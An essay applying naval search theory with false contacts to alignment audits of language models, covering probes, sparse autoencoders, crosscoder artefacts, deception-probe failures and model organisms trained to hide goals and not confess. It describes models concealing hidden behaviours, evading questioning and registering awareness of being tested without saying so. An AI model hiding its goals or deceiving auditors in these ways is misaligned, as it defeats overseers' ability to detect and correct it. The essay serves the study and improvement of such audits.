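# Search theory with false contacts, applied to interpretability findings

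## Searching when most signals are not the target

Search theory is the branch of operations research that studies how to look for something with limited effort when its position is uncertain. It dates from the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted better ways to find submarines. In *Search Theory*, Richardson (1986) traces it to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group, who had worked out many of the basic concepts by the spring of 1942. Searchers later used it to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off the Spanish coast in 1966 and for the submarine Scorpion in 1968. Coast guards use it to plan rescues, and the search for the airliner MH370 drew on it.

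Much of search theory assumes that the searcher recognizes the target on finding it. A smaller branch covers searches in which many signals come from something else and each takes time to check. For example, a sonar echo may come from a submarine or a whale. People who audit neural networks have a similar difficulty when they look inside a network for a hidden goal, because their tools pick out many suspicious things that are unrelated to one. No published work appears to apply these search models to such audits, so the connection made here is an inference from two separate literatures. A theorem about search holds for an audit only to the extent that the audit meets the theorem's assumptions.

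### Effort, prior and detection function

A planner starts by dividing up the places where the target could be and giving each a probability of containing it. These probabilities form the prior. A detection function then gives the probability of finding the target in a place with a given amount of effort, if it is there. *The Theory of Search* (1996), a U.S. Coast Guard primer for rescue planners, multiplies the two probabilities to get the probability of success. If an area has a 75% chance of containing a life raft, and a search has a 60% chance of detecting a raft that is there, the search succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

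If the first pass fails, the searched area's share of the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. A second pass with a 70% chance of detection adds 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the probability of success, for 0.66 in all, and leaves 0.09 in the area. The unsearched water still holds its original 0.25. So if both passes fail, the chance that the raft is there is 0.25 out of the remaining 0.34, or about three in four, up from one in four at the outset.

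Effort has an exact meaning here. The U.S. Coast Guard primer defines it as sweep width times speed times hours, where the sweep width is the effective width of the strip that a sensor clears as it moves. Sweep width depends on the object and the weather as well as on the sensor, and a tired lookout in a rough sea has a smaller one. Take a boat with a sweep width of 2 nautical miles, making 10 knots in an area of 200 square miles. In ten hours it puts in 200 square miles of effort, exactly the size of the area. If its path wanders at random, though, it will have crossed some water twice and missed some altogether. For a random search of this kind the probability of having found the target after a time t is

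P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the searcher comes upon the target, equal to sweep width times speed divided by area. For the boat, λ is 0.1 per hour. The probability of success is 63% after ten hours, 86% after twenty and 95% after thirty, and the average time to find the target is 1/λ, or ten hours.

A perfect sensor on evenly spaced parallel tracks would reach 100% after the first ten. The primer treats random search as a floor for what an organised search should achieve, but also as a reasonable estimate in practice, because drift and navigational error make real searches more random than their plans. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought the exponential form fairly realistic for many military uses but saw definite drawbacks in others. Audits need extra care because the law requires different stretches of the search to be independent, and fifty variants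 of one question to a chatbot are hardly independent.

The prior can also mislead. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, assumes that the detection function is objective because it comes from physical laws or repeated testing, while the prior is the planner's belief. Suppose there are two cells, the planner gives the first a prior of 0.8, and effort y in the right cell finds the target with probability 1 − e^(−y). The plan that looks best to the planner puts the first 1.39 units of effort into the first cell. At that point the planner calculates a 60% chance of having found the target, but the true chance is zero if the target is in the second cell.

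### Contacts and investigations

To find an object, a searcher has to both detect and recognise it. The U.S. Coast Guard primer gives the example of the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar detects ships as well as icebergs. The operators tell them apart by working out each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps. In rescue work, somebody often has to go and look at the object to identify it. From the second chapter on, the primer's author, J. R. Frost, sets this problem aside by using "detection" to mean detection with correct identification.

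Dobbie (1974), in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, a report to the Office of Naval Research, observed that search theory and search plans had developed "almost entirely without explicit consideration of false contacts", and named a model by Stone and Stanshine as the first serious attempt to include them. More than thirty years later, Kress, Lin and Szechtman (2008), in *Optimal discrete search with imperfect specificity*, still listed many studies of discrete search, in which the searcher looks in one cell at a time, that treated every recorded detection as the target. Their motivating example is a search for a hostage held somewhere in a city. A sensor scans the city area by area, and a ground team goes to any area where the sensor signals. Because the sensor can be wrong, the model has to include the ground team and count the time it takes as part of the search.

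Iida, Hohzaki and Kaiho (1997), in *Optimal Investigating Search Maximizing the Detection Probability*, describe the two stages in general form. The searcher begins with a *broad search*, a quick scan that produces *contacts*, which are signals that might be the target. The searcher estimates from each contact's features how likely it is to be the target, then either ignores it or interrupts the broad search for an *investigation*, a close examination of that one contact. No new contacts arrive during an investigation, which ends when the searcher confirms the target or gives up. After giving up, the searcher returns to the broad search. Iida and colleagues use "detection" only for a successful investigation. A *false contact* is one caused by anything other than the target, whether a real object or noise.

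*Sensitivity* is the probability that a method signals when the target is present, and the *false-alarm rate* is the probability that it signals on an item when the target is absent. (Kress and colleagues use specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.) The *false-contact rate* is the number of false contacts per hour of broad search, so a method with a low false-alarm rate can still have a high false-contact rate if it scans many items an hour. The *effective detection rate* is the rate of finding the target per hour of total effort, including time spent on investigations.

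### The audit of a neural network

A language model is a neural network that produces text. Each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes as opaque to a human reader. Interpretability is the attempt to make sense of them. An alignment audit uses interpretability and ordinary questioning to look for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used a tool that translates activations into text during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output did not mention this, and then checked these findings by independent methods.

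Such work has become more urgent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts much more of its effort into present-day safety, in part because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Developers also base arguments on what audits fail to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's alignment assessment as one reason to think that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is unlikely.

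An auditor has several tools for looking inside a model. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a model with a secret trigger is about to act on it. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, splits the activations into many features, each of which ideally has one meaning. *Steering* means changing the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector, and watching how the output changes. An auditor can investigate a suspicious feature by steering with it to see whether it affects behaviour, and some auditors also use steering to generate leads.

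To test these instruments, researchers build *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 of them. Some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, while others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everybody else. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent, itself a language model, questions each model, with or without an extra tool, until it has used a fixed budget of 25,000 written tokens (words or pieces of words). It then names ten candidate behaviours, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so a false lead only uses up tokens.

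One case shows both stages of a search. The model expresses scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The contacts were SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of governmental systems. The agent then investigated by questioning the model about AI policy until a bias against regulation in that one field became clear.

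| In a search | In an audit |
|---|---|
| Target | A hidden goal or behaviour, which may be absent |
| Location | A feature, a layer, or a kind of conversation |
| Prior | The auditor's beliefs about where a hidden goal would show, and whether there is one |
| Effort | Auditor hours, tokens or computing time |
| Detection function | The chance of finding a goal of a given kind as effort grows |
| Broad search | Running probes or scanning SAE features over many prompts |
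| Contact | A probe hit, a suspicious feature or another lead |
| False contact | A lead with some other cause |
| Investigation | Steering, targeted questions and other tests of one lead |
| Trials with a known object | Audits of model organisms |

The analogy is weakest for location. A raft is in one place, whereas a hidden goal may show up in several features at once, or in none that the SAE separates out. The analogy holds better for the possible absence of a target, since rescue planners also receive alerts without knowing whether anyone is in distress.

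The practice of measuring detection in trials carries over fairly well from search theory to auditing models. The Coast Guard's research centre estimated sweep widths by recording the ranges at which searchers detected various objects under various conditions. Similarly, an auditor can measure sensitivity only on a model whose hidden behaviour somebody already knows. How far the result applies to other models is uncertain. Averaged over tools, the agent of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though the types had the same hidden behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had trained in the behaviour and its concealment. Nobody knows which type a goal that arose by accident would resemble.

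### Why most contacts are false

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 candidate features and believes there is a 0.2 probability that one of them is the target, a feature that represents a hidden goal, and a 0.8 probability that none is. The auditor's test flags the target with probability 0.9 and any other feature with probability 0.01. On average, the test produces 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 true hits and about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 false hits, so the probability that a given hit is real is 0.18/10.18, or about 1.8%.

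The calculation for a single feature gives the same answer. Before the test, each feature has a chance of 0.2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000, of being the target. A hit is strong evidence because the test is 90 times as likely to signal on the target as on any other feature. It multiplies the odds by 90, but the starting chance is so small that the new chance is still only about 1 in 57.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the chance that a hit is real only from 1.8% to 2%. Even if the auditor knew that one of the thousand features was the target, eleven in twelve hits would be false. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. Cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the chance that a hit is real to 15%, and reaching 50% would require a rate of about 0.00018. The test is still worth running at 0.01 because it narrows a thousand features to about ten. But in four audits out of five, none of the features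 is the target, and the auditor still has about ten hits to check.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the real values could easily be worse. A thousand candidates is a modest number. The SAE tool from Sheshadri and colleagues takes the 50 strongest features at every token of 50 prompts. If each prompt had 20 tokens, that would give 50,000 readings, many of them repeats. The raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages.

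*SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict the results of clinical trials, offers a rough check on the false-alarm rate. It compares how often SAE features and random directions in the activations pass tests of interpretability. On the task of predicting whether a trial would be completed, 46% of SAE features and 20% of random directions passed a standard test. On a harder test the figures were 25% and 4%. Random directions were not trained to mean anything, so their passes can be treated roughly as false alarms, although testing whether a feature has a recognisable meaning is quite different from testing whether it represents a hidden goal. If the auditor's test had a false-alarm rate of 4%, the thousand features would produce about 40 false hits, and a hit would have a 0.4% chance of being the target. At 20%, there would be about 200 false hits, and the chance would be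 less than 0.1%.

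## False targets, noise and artefacts: the kinds of spurious finding

The last calculation treated all false hits alike, as mistakes that took time to check. False contacts at sea differ in how a searcher can eliminate them. Search theory distinguishes those caused by a real object from those that are not, and much of this distinction also applies to findings about neural networks.

### Objects and noise

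Dobbie gives the example of a ship hunting a submerged submarine with active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for reflections. Wrecks on the seabed, seamounts, whales and other marine life also reflect the sound. The submarine can also release chemicals that react with the water to make a decoy cloud of bubbles. All of these are real objects, and only a close inspection can tell them from the target with certainty. Other false contacts come from noise. The equipment's performance and the water the sound passes through both fluctuate, and some of these fluctuations look like an echo.

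A wreck is a *false target*. Once the searcher has inspected it and recorded its position, perhaps with a buoy, nobody needs to inspect it again. A *noise contact* is not caused by any object. Iida and colleagues observe that investigating one usually gives no positive evidence that it was false, so the searcher keeps failing to confirm it and rules nothing out by giving up. They compare the process to sampling with replacement.

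False targets and noise can take up very different amounts of time in a long search. Suppose an area contains ten wrecks, and each takes an hour to inspect. They can take up at most ten hours, however long the search goes on. Noise that produces one contact every two hours of broad search will produce about 50 in the first hundred hours and another 50 in the next hundred. Finding a wreck also reduces the number left to find. If there are ten and the searcher has marked four with buoys, six remain. Dobbie's earlier paper, *Some Search Problems with False Contacts* (1973), showed that the best plan therefore depends, in general, on how many false targets the searcher has found so far. The searcher needs good records to use this information, because the effort actually applied almost always differs from the plan.

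A whale is a real object and a close look will identify it, but marking its position with a buoy is no use because the whale swims away. False contacts therefore differ in whether an investigation can show what they are, and in whether the answer will still hold the next time the signal appears.

### Four kinds of spurious finding

We can sort misleading interpretability findings into four kinds by asking the same two questions about them. This classification is an inference from search theory, and the comparisons with searches at sea are loose.

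| Kind | What lies behind it | Can an auditor identify and mark it? | Nearest case at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance hit | An accident of the sample | No, but it tends to vanish on new data | Noise |
| Real feature with another meaning | Something the network does represent, such as talk about deception | Yes, for as long as the network stays the same | A wreck |
| Artefact of the method | A flaw in how the tool describes the network | Yes, often many at once, after somebody has understood the flaw | A faulty sonar set |
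| Evidence created by the intervention | A state that the auditor's own test brought about | Only with a different kind of test | An echo from the searcher's own wake |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) divides these failures differently, into errors of estimation, explanations that fit badly, cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and cases where the thing measured is not the thing claimed. These categories describe what went wrong in the inference, but what the auditor can do about the lead matters more for planning a search.

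### Chance hits and random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested each small region separately and did not correct for the very large number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues reproduced the effect in a neural network. They took BERT, an older language model, replaced all its weights with random numbers, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. In each layer they found the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with the review being positive. Some components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing.

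At a significance threshold of 0.05, a thousand tests of unrelated quantities would give about 50 false hits on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers it to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%. Méloux and colleagues did not expect their correlations to remain significant after this correction.

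A chance hit, like noise at sea, offers nothing to identify. Unlike noise at sea, it recurs exactly when the same prompts are run through the same network, because the activations are the same each time. An auditor who repeats the test this way therefore learns nothing new. The chance variation comes from the choice of prompts, so it takes new prompts to remove it.

The random network also produced a result that is harder to dismiss. A simple probe trained on its activations predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing, even on sentences left out of its training. For such cases Méloux and colleagues propose a test against a *null model*, a version of the network that cannot contain the mechanism in question. The auditor chooses a score T, such as the accuracy of a probe, and measures it on the real network to get T_obs. The auditor then randomises the weights, trains a new probe,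 records its score, and does this B times in all. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number B of random networks. The choice of B only limits how small p can get. The smallest possible value is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 networks and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100.

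They tried this on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment in the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. This does not prove that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. In the second task, probes for parts of speech beat probes on random networks only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input, and it remains after passing through random layers.

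The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in position. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the last layer. So the trained layers add something, but far less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

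To reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00005 when applying this test to the thousand features of the earlier example, the auditor would need at least 19,999 random networks. The auditor can use far fewer by letting T be the best score among all thousand features, in the real network and in each random one. Twenty random networks are then enough to test whether the best feature stands out at the 5% level.

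Comparing against a random network also can't rule out every spurious finding. A random network has no hidden goal, but it also hasn't learned to represent lies, fiction or fraud. A feature for any of these comes from training, so it would pass the test easily even though it has nothing to do with a hidden goal. A better null model would be a network with the same training except for whatever produced the goal. Researchers who build model organisms can make such a network, but an auditor with a new commercial model usually doesn't have one.

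### Real features that mean something else

Language models learn from text full of novels, news reports about fraud and arguments about honesty, so unsurprisingly they represent deception as a subject. When an auditor is looking for deception by the model itself, this representation is a false target, like a wreck on the seabed during a search for a submarine. It is real and lasting, but it isn't what the auditor is looking for. The best evidence on how often auditing tools confuse the two comes from deception probes.

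A common way to train a deception probe is to tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then force it to produce the same factual statement either way. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model was given. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested probes of this type on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using ten sets of honest and deceptive responses. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The standard probe averaged 0.689. On one set, in which the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive.

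In one false positive, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, even if this meant leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies judged the answer correctly. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

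Other work has produced similar errors on purpose. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested existing deception probes on responses that contain falsehoods without intent to deceive. Some were sarcastic or came from a game in which only wrong answers count. In others, the model was translating a deceptive line or reciting it like an actor in rehearsal. The probes often had high false-positive rates on these responses.

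Researchers disagree about what the probes respond to. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes in different ways, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But a probe could get the same result by detecting the instruction itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment using inserted responses that state nothing about the fact in question. There was no lie to detect, yet the probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A high score on this kind of task is therefore weak evidence of lie detection. This matters in an audit because a model with a hidden goal will not have been instructed to deceive.

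In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether probes confuse truth with things that usually accompany it. They built three sets of questions that separate the two. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, which breaks the instruction, while a wrong answer appears in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will rate the wrong answer as the true one. The second set uses examples that reward false answers, which makes a false answer the more likely continuation. The third gives the model a character who privately believes something false. All eight probes they tested from earlier work failed at least one of the three tests.

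They also trained a probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. This fits the comparison with a wreck, because once researchers knew what the old probes were responding to, they could train a new one to ignore it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give another reason to think the fault lies mostly in the probes. Their probe, trained on role-playing scenarios, scored only 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Restricting it to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions in the activations raised these scores by more than 0.2. They chose the directions using labelled examples from the new tasks, so the gain is an upper limit. Still, the activations contained the useful information, and the full probe had relied on surface features of its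 training data instead. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), newer probes for false statements do well even with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

Marking a false target is more likely to hide real ones in a network than at sea, where a buoy marks only one spot. An auditor who finds that a deception probe responds to fiction may ignore all its hits on fiction, but a model can lie while writing fiction, and the auditor would then miss it. It is better to mark the individual feature or retrain the probe, and then measure sensitivity again.

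### Artefacts of the method

Some findings persist across prompts and look like real targets, but they are artefacts of the tool and correspond to nothing the network has learned. Much of the evidence for this comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because researchers judge them largely by whether their features seem meaningful.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A second language model wrote an explanation of each feature, based on the text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge which marked words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random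 versions did noticeably worse in smaller models. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and its scores fell to near chance.

The features from the random networks were less interesting, however. Each tended to respond to one word or a few, whereas features in the trained network became less tied to single words in the later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has structure that an SAE can pick out, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it. They conclude that a good average interpretability score does not show that SAEs have learned something from a trained model, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from one.

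In a related experiment, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) left the network unchanged but fixed some parts of the SAE at random values, or kept them close to their initial values, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for normal ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's knowledge. If an SAE can do this well with directions it did not have to learn, passing such tests is weak evidence that a feature corresponds to anything in the network.

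Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an SAE found. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, three of four leading kinds of SAE accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the features. The fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features found were common ones. A feature for a hidden goal that is seldom active would probably be rare, so an SAE may miss the target as well as produce false contacts.

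The clearest account of how a method can produce spurious findings concerns *crosscoders*. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it describes two models at once, usually a base model and a further-trained version of it. Each feature, or latent, has one direction in each model. If a latent's direction in the base model has shrunk to zero length, the latent appears to belong only to the further-trained model. An auditor would find such a latent very interesting because it might represent something that the further training introduced, such as a hidden goal.

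Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these latents are present in both models. The cause is a penalty in the training of the original crosscoder, which keeps its descriptions simple. For a latent with activation f, the penalty is

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

If a concept is present in the base model but contributes little there, the penalty for describing it can exceed the gain in accuracy. Training then pushes the base direction to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur when a concept has the same strength in both models. The crosscoder can describe it with one shared latent, or with one latent for the base model and another for the chat model. The penalty is the same either way because the two lengths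 add up to the same total, so a concept common to both models can appear unique to the chat model.

Their check, called Latent Scaling, asks how much a supposedly chat-only latent helps to reconstruct the activations of the base model. It finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that best fits the base activations, does the same for the chat activations, and takes the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

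A ratio near zero means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. Calculating the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses helps distinguish the two faults. Decoupling shows up in the reconstructed part and shrinkage in the remainder.

For Gemma 2 2B, the original type of crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as genuine if its ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructed part and below 0.2 for the remainder, and most of the 3,176 failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that, instead of using the penalty, keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of text. Most of its chat-only latents were genuine.

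They confirmed this by adding latents to the base model's activations and measuring how far its predictions moved towards the chat model's. With the new crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first few words of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the other half, but ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling did identify the ones that closed more of it.

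An auditor could have spent weeks checking those latents one by one. Because Minder and colleagues understood the flaw, they could clear most of them at once and then prevent more from appearing. Noise can't be cleared all at once or prevented, and marking one wreck with a buoy doesn't help searchers recognise the next.

### Evidence created by the intervention

The checks that an auditor uses to confirm a lead can themselves produce spurious evidence. In *activation patching*, for example, the researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and a corrupted version, copies one component's activation from the normal run into the corrupted one, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. If much of it returns, the component seems to be responsible. But Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a corrupted prompt can push activations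 outside their usual range and create meaningless effects. The choice of what to measure can even reverse the ranking of components. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching part of an activation produced a convincing effect by switching on an alternative pathway. Steering can also produce false evidence. For example, pushing a model towards honesty can make it confess to things it does not do.

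False contacts created by the investigation itself fit the search models worst. Iida and colleagues assume that no new contacts arrive during an investigation. In the models with moving targets, Dobbie assumes that the searcher rarely reaches the wrong verdict after investigating. That is reasonable enough for noise, because investigating a contact produced by noise won't confirm it. But an intervention can falsely confirm a false lead, and the search then stops in the wrong place.

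Repeating the same intervention will not expose the error. Lan and colleagues recommend patching with several sets of prompts to see how much the result varies. For steering, an auditor could add a random vector of the same size for comparison, and check whether the model ever shows the behaviour without steering. A real hidden behaviour ought to appear in the model's ordinary operation, though perhaps only in rare circumstances.

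### Hard cases

Some findings do not fit neatly into one of the four kinds. An SAE feature that responds to a single word in a random network belongs with the wrecks, although it looks like an artefact because the network has learned nothing. The word is in the text and leaves a trace in the activations, so the SAE has described something that exists. The finding is false only as a claim about what the network has learned. The sentiment probe on the random BERT also belongs with the wrecks, because it worked on new sentences, whereas the uncorrected correlations were mostly chance.

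Studies disagree about whether a probe should flag false statements made in role-play. When a model playing a medieval peasant says something false about the world, *Position* counts the statement as honest and a hit on it as a false positive. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model would say as its ordinary assistant self, so they count false statements by a model playing a medieval physician as lies, and they fault a probe that does not flag them. So the same kind of hit is a false contact in one study and a detection in the other. An auditor has to define the target before counting false contacts, and cannot use a published false-positive rate from a study that defined the target differently.

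Two findings can also compete without either being false. Méloux and colleagues give a small example in which a system copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either component is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. An auditor who has confirmed A might therefore dismiss B as a false contact, even though both are parts of the target. Removing A would leave the behaviour intact, because B is enough by itself. If the auditor holds the input at 0 and forces each component to 1 in turn, the output becomes 1 both times. Only an explanation that includes both components predicts this result.

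The last kind of false contact comes from the target itself. Dobbie treats these separately from contacts with an independent source. The distinction matters because a submarine's bubble cloud, though a false contact, is evidence that a submarine has been there. Similarly, a model that has learned to hide a goal might have a feature for changing the subject when somebody asks about its motives. For an auditor looking for the goal itself, that feature would be a false contact, but also a good reason to keep looking.

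### Whether spurious findings come in clusters

Many search models assume that false contacts arise independently, and they usually use the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events that occur at a steady average rate without affecting one another. Dobbie argued that it is the natural choice for a searcher who knows very little about the false targets. He also found that it is the only distribution for which finding and removing one false target gives the searcher no information about how many are left.

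Chance hits may come close to this, at least for unrelated features tested on separate prompts, but the other kinds probably do not. The eight probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested came from different research groups, yet many made the same mistakes because truth was correlated with obedience or likelihood in their training data. Two faults in one training method affected most of the 3,176 chat-only latents. Even chance hits can cluster if the auditor tests many layers, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information.

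Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe for each of 16 types of deception and correlated the probes' scores across all the test responses. The probes fell into four groups. In one, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had a correlation of about 0.85 with one another, while the correlation in a second group was only 0.53. The test responses included real deception, on which good probes should agree, so these correlations don't reflect false positives alone. Still, they show that six probes with different names can provide little more information than one.

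This affects how much weight an auditor should give to agreement between tests. In the example with a thousand features, a hit from a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 had a 1.8% chance of being the target. Suppose a second test with the same rates also signals on that feature. If the two tests err independently, both signal on the target with probability 0.81 and on any other feature with probability 0.0001. Agreement is then 8,100 times as likely for the target as for any other feature, and the chance that the hit is real rises to 62%. If the second test always signals when the first does, the chance stays at 1.8%. Real pairs of tests fall between these two cases, and an auditor can find out where only by running both tests on features known not to be the target or on models known not to contain it.

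Clustering also makes the number of spurious leads found so far useful for predicting how many remain. For example, half of all networks might average 2 spurious leads and the other half 18, with the number in each group following a Poisson distribution. Before seeing any results, an auditor should expect 5 spurious leads in each half of a network's features. If the first half contains six, the network is almost certainly from the group averaging 18, and the expected number in the second half rises to about 9. If the first half contains none, the expected number falls to about 1. Under a single Poisson distribution with an average of 10, the expected number would be 5 regardless of what the first half contained.

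Clustering does not change the average number of spurious leads, so an estimate of the average time they take may still hold. But it makes that time vary much more between audits, so a time budget based on the average will often be far too generous or far too small. Leads with a common cause can also be quick to clear. If ten hits all come from text about fraud, an auditor who works out the reason for one may be able to dismiss the other nine in minutes. It is therefore useful to group leads by likely cause before investigating any of them.

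## How false contacts slow a search

Checking a false contact, such as a whale, takes time away from the search for a submarine. McCray (2017), in *Optimal semi-adaptive search with false targets*, gives underwater recovery and mine warfare as examples of operations that false targets can seriously impede when checking them takes a lot of time or resources. The delay depends mainly on how often false contacts turn up and how long each takes to check.

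Philip Morse, who headed the US Navy's first operations research group, illustrated the effect of false contacts with a search for a book on a large set of shelves. The searcher keeps noticing titles that seem right and stepping closer to check them. Morse's handbook chapter *Search Theory* (1974) assumes that these false alarms lower the rate of a random search but leave its exponential form unchanged, which agrees roughly with experiment. When the books are in random order, people search at an effective rate of 100 to 200 books a minute, false alarms included. At 150 a minute, finding one book among 1,500 would take ten minutes on average.

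### The effective detection rate

Suppose that broad search meets the target at a rate of λ per hour and false contacts at a rate of φ per hour, and that each false contact takes τ hours to check. As in the model of Iida and colleagues, broad search stops during a check. In z hours of broad search the searcher meets φz false contacts on average, and checking them takes φτz hours. If the total time is T, then

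z + φτz = T, so z = T / (1 + φτ)

Only a fraction 1/(1 + φτ) of the time goes to broad search, and the effective detection rate is

λ / (1 + φτ)

Each hour of broad search creates φτ hours of checking. An auditor can estimate φτ from a time log by dividing the hours spent on false leads by the hours spent scanning. *Optimum Search for Objects Having Unknown Arrival Times*, an early model for missile defence, allows for false alarms similarly, by letting the cost of each scan include them.

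In a search with λ = 0.05 per hour, τ = 6 hours and 100 hours in total, the probability of finding the target without false contacts is 1 − e^(−5), or about 0.993. If noise produces one false contact every two hours of broad search, so that φ = 0.5 per hour, each hour of broad search leads to three hours of checking, and only 25 of the 100 hours go to broad search. The effective rate falls from 0.05 to 0.0125 per hour, and the probability of success falls to 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 0.71. The average time to find the target rises from 20 hours to 80.

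### What marking saves

The noise in this example never runs out. Suppose instead that the false contacts come from ten wrecks, which the searcher can mark after one check, and that broad search meets each wreck at the same rate as the target, 0.05 per hour. The initial rate of false contacts is again 0.5 per hour, but it falls as the searcher marks the wrecks. After z hours of broad search the searcher has found 10(1 − e^(−0.05z)) of them on average, at six hours each, so

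z + 60(1 − e^(−0.05z)) = 100

The solution is z ≈ 46, so the searcher spends about 46 hours on broad search and the other 54 checking about nine wrecks. The probability of finding the target is about 0.90.

| Total hours | No false contacts | Ten wrecks, marked once checked | Endless noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 200 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.92 |

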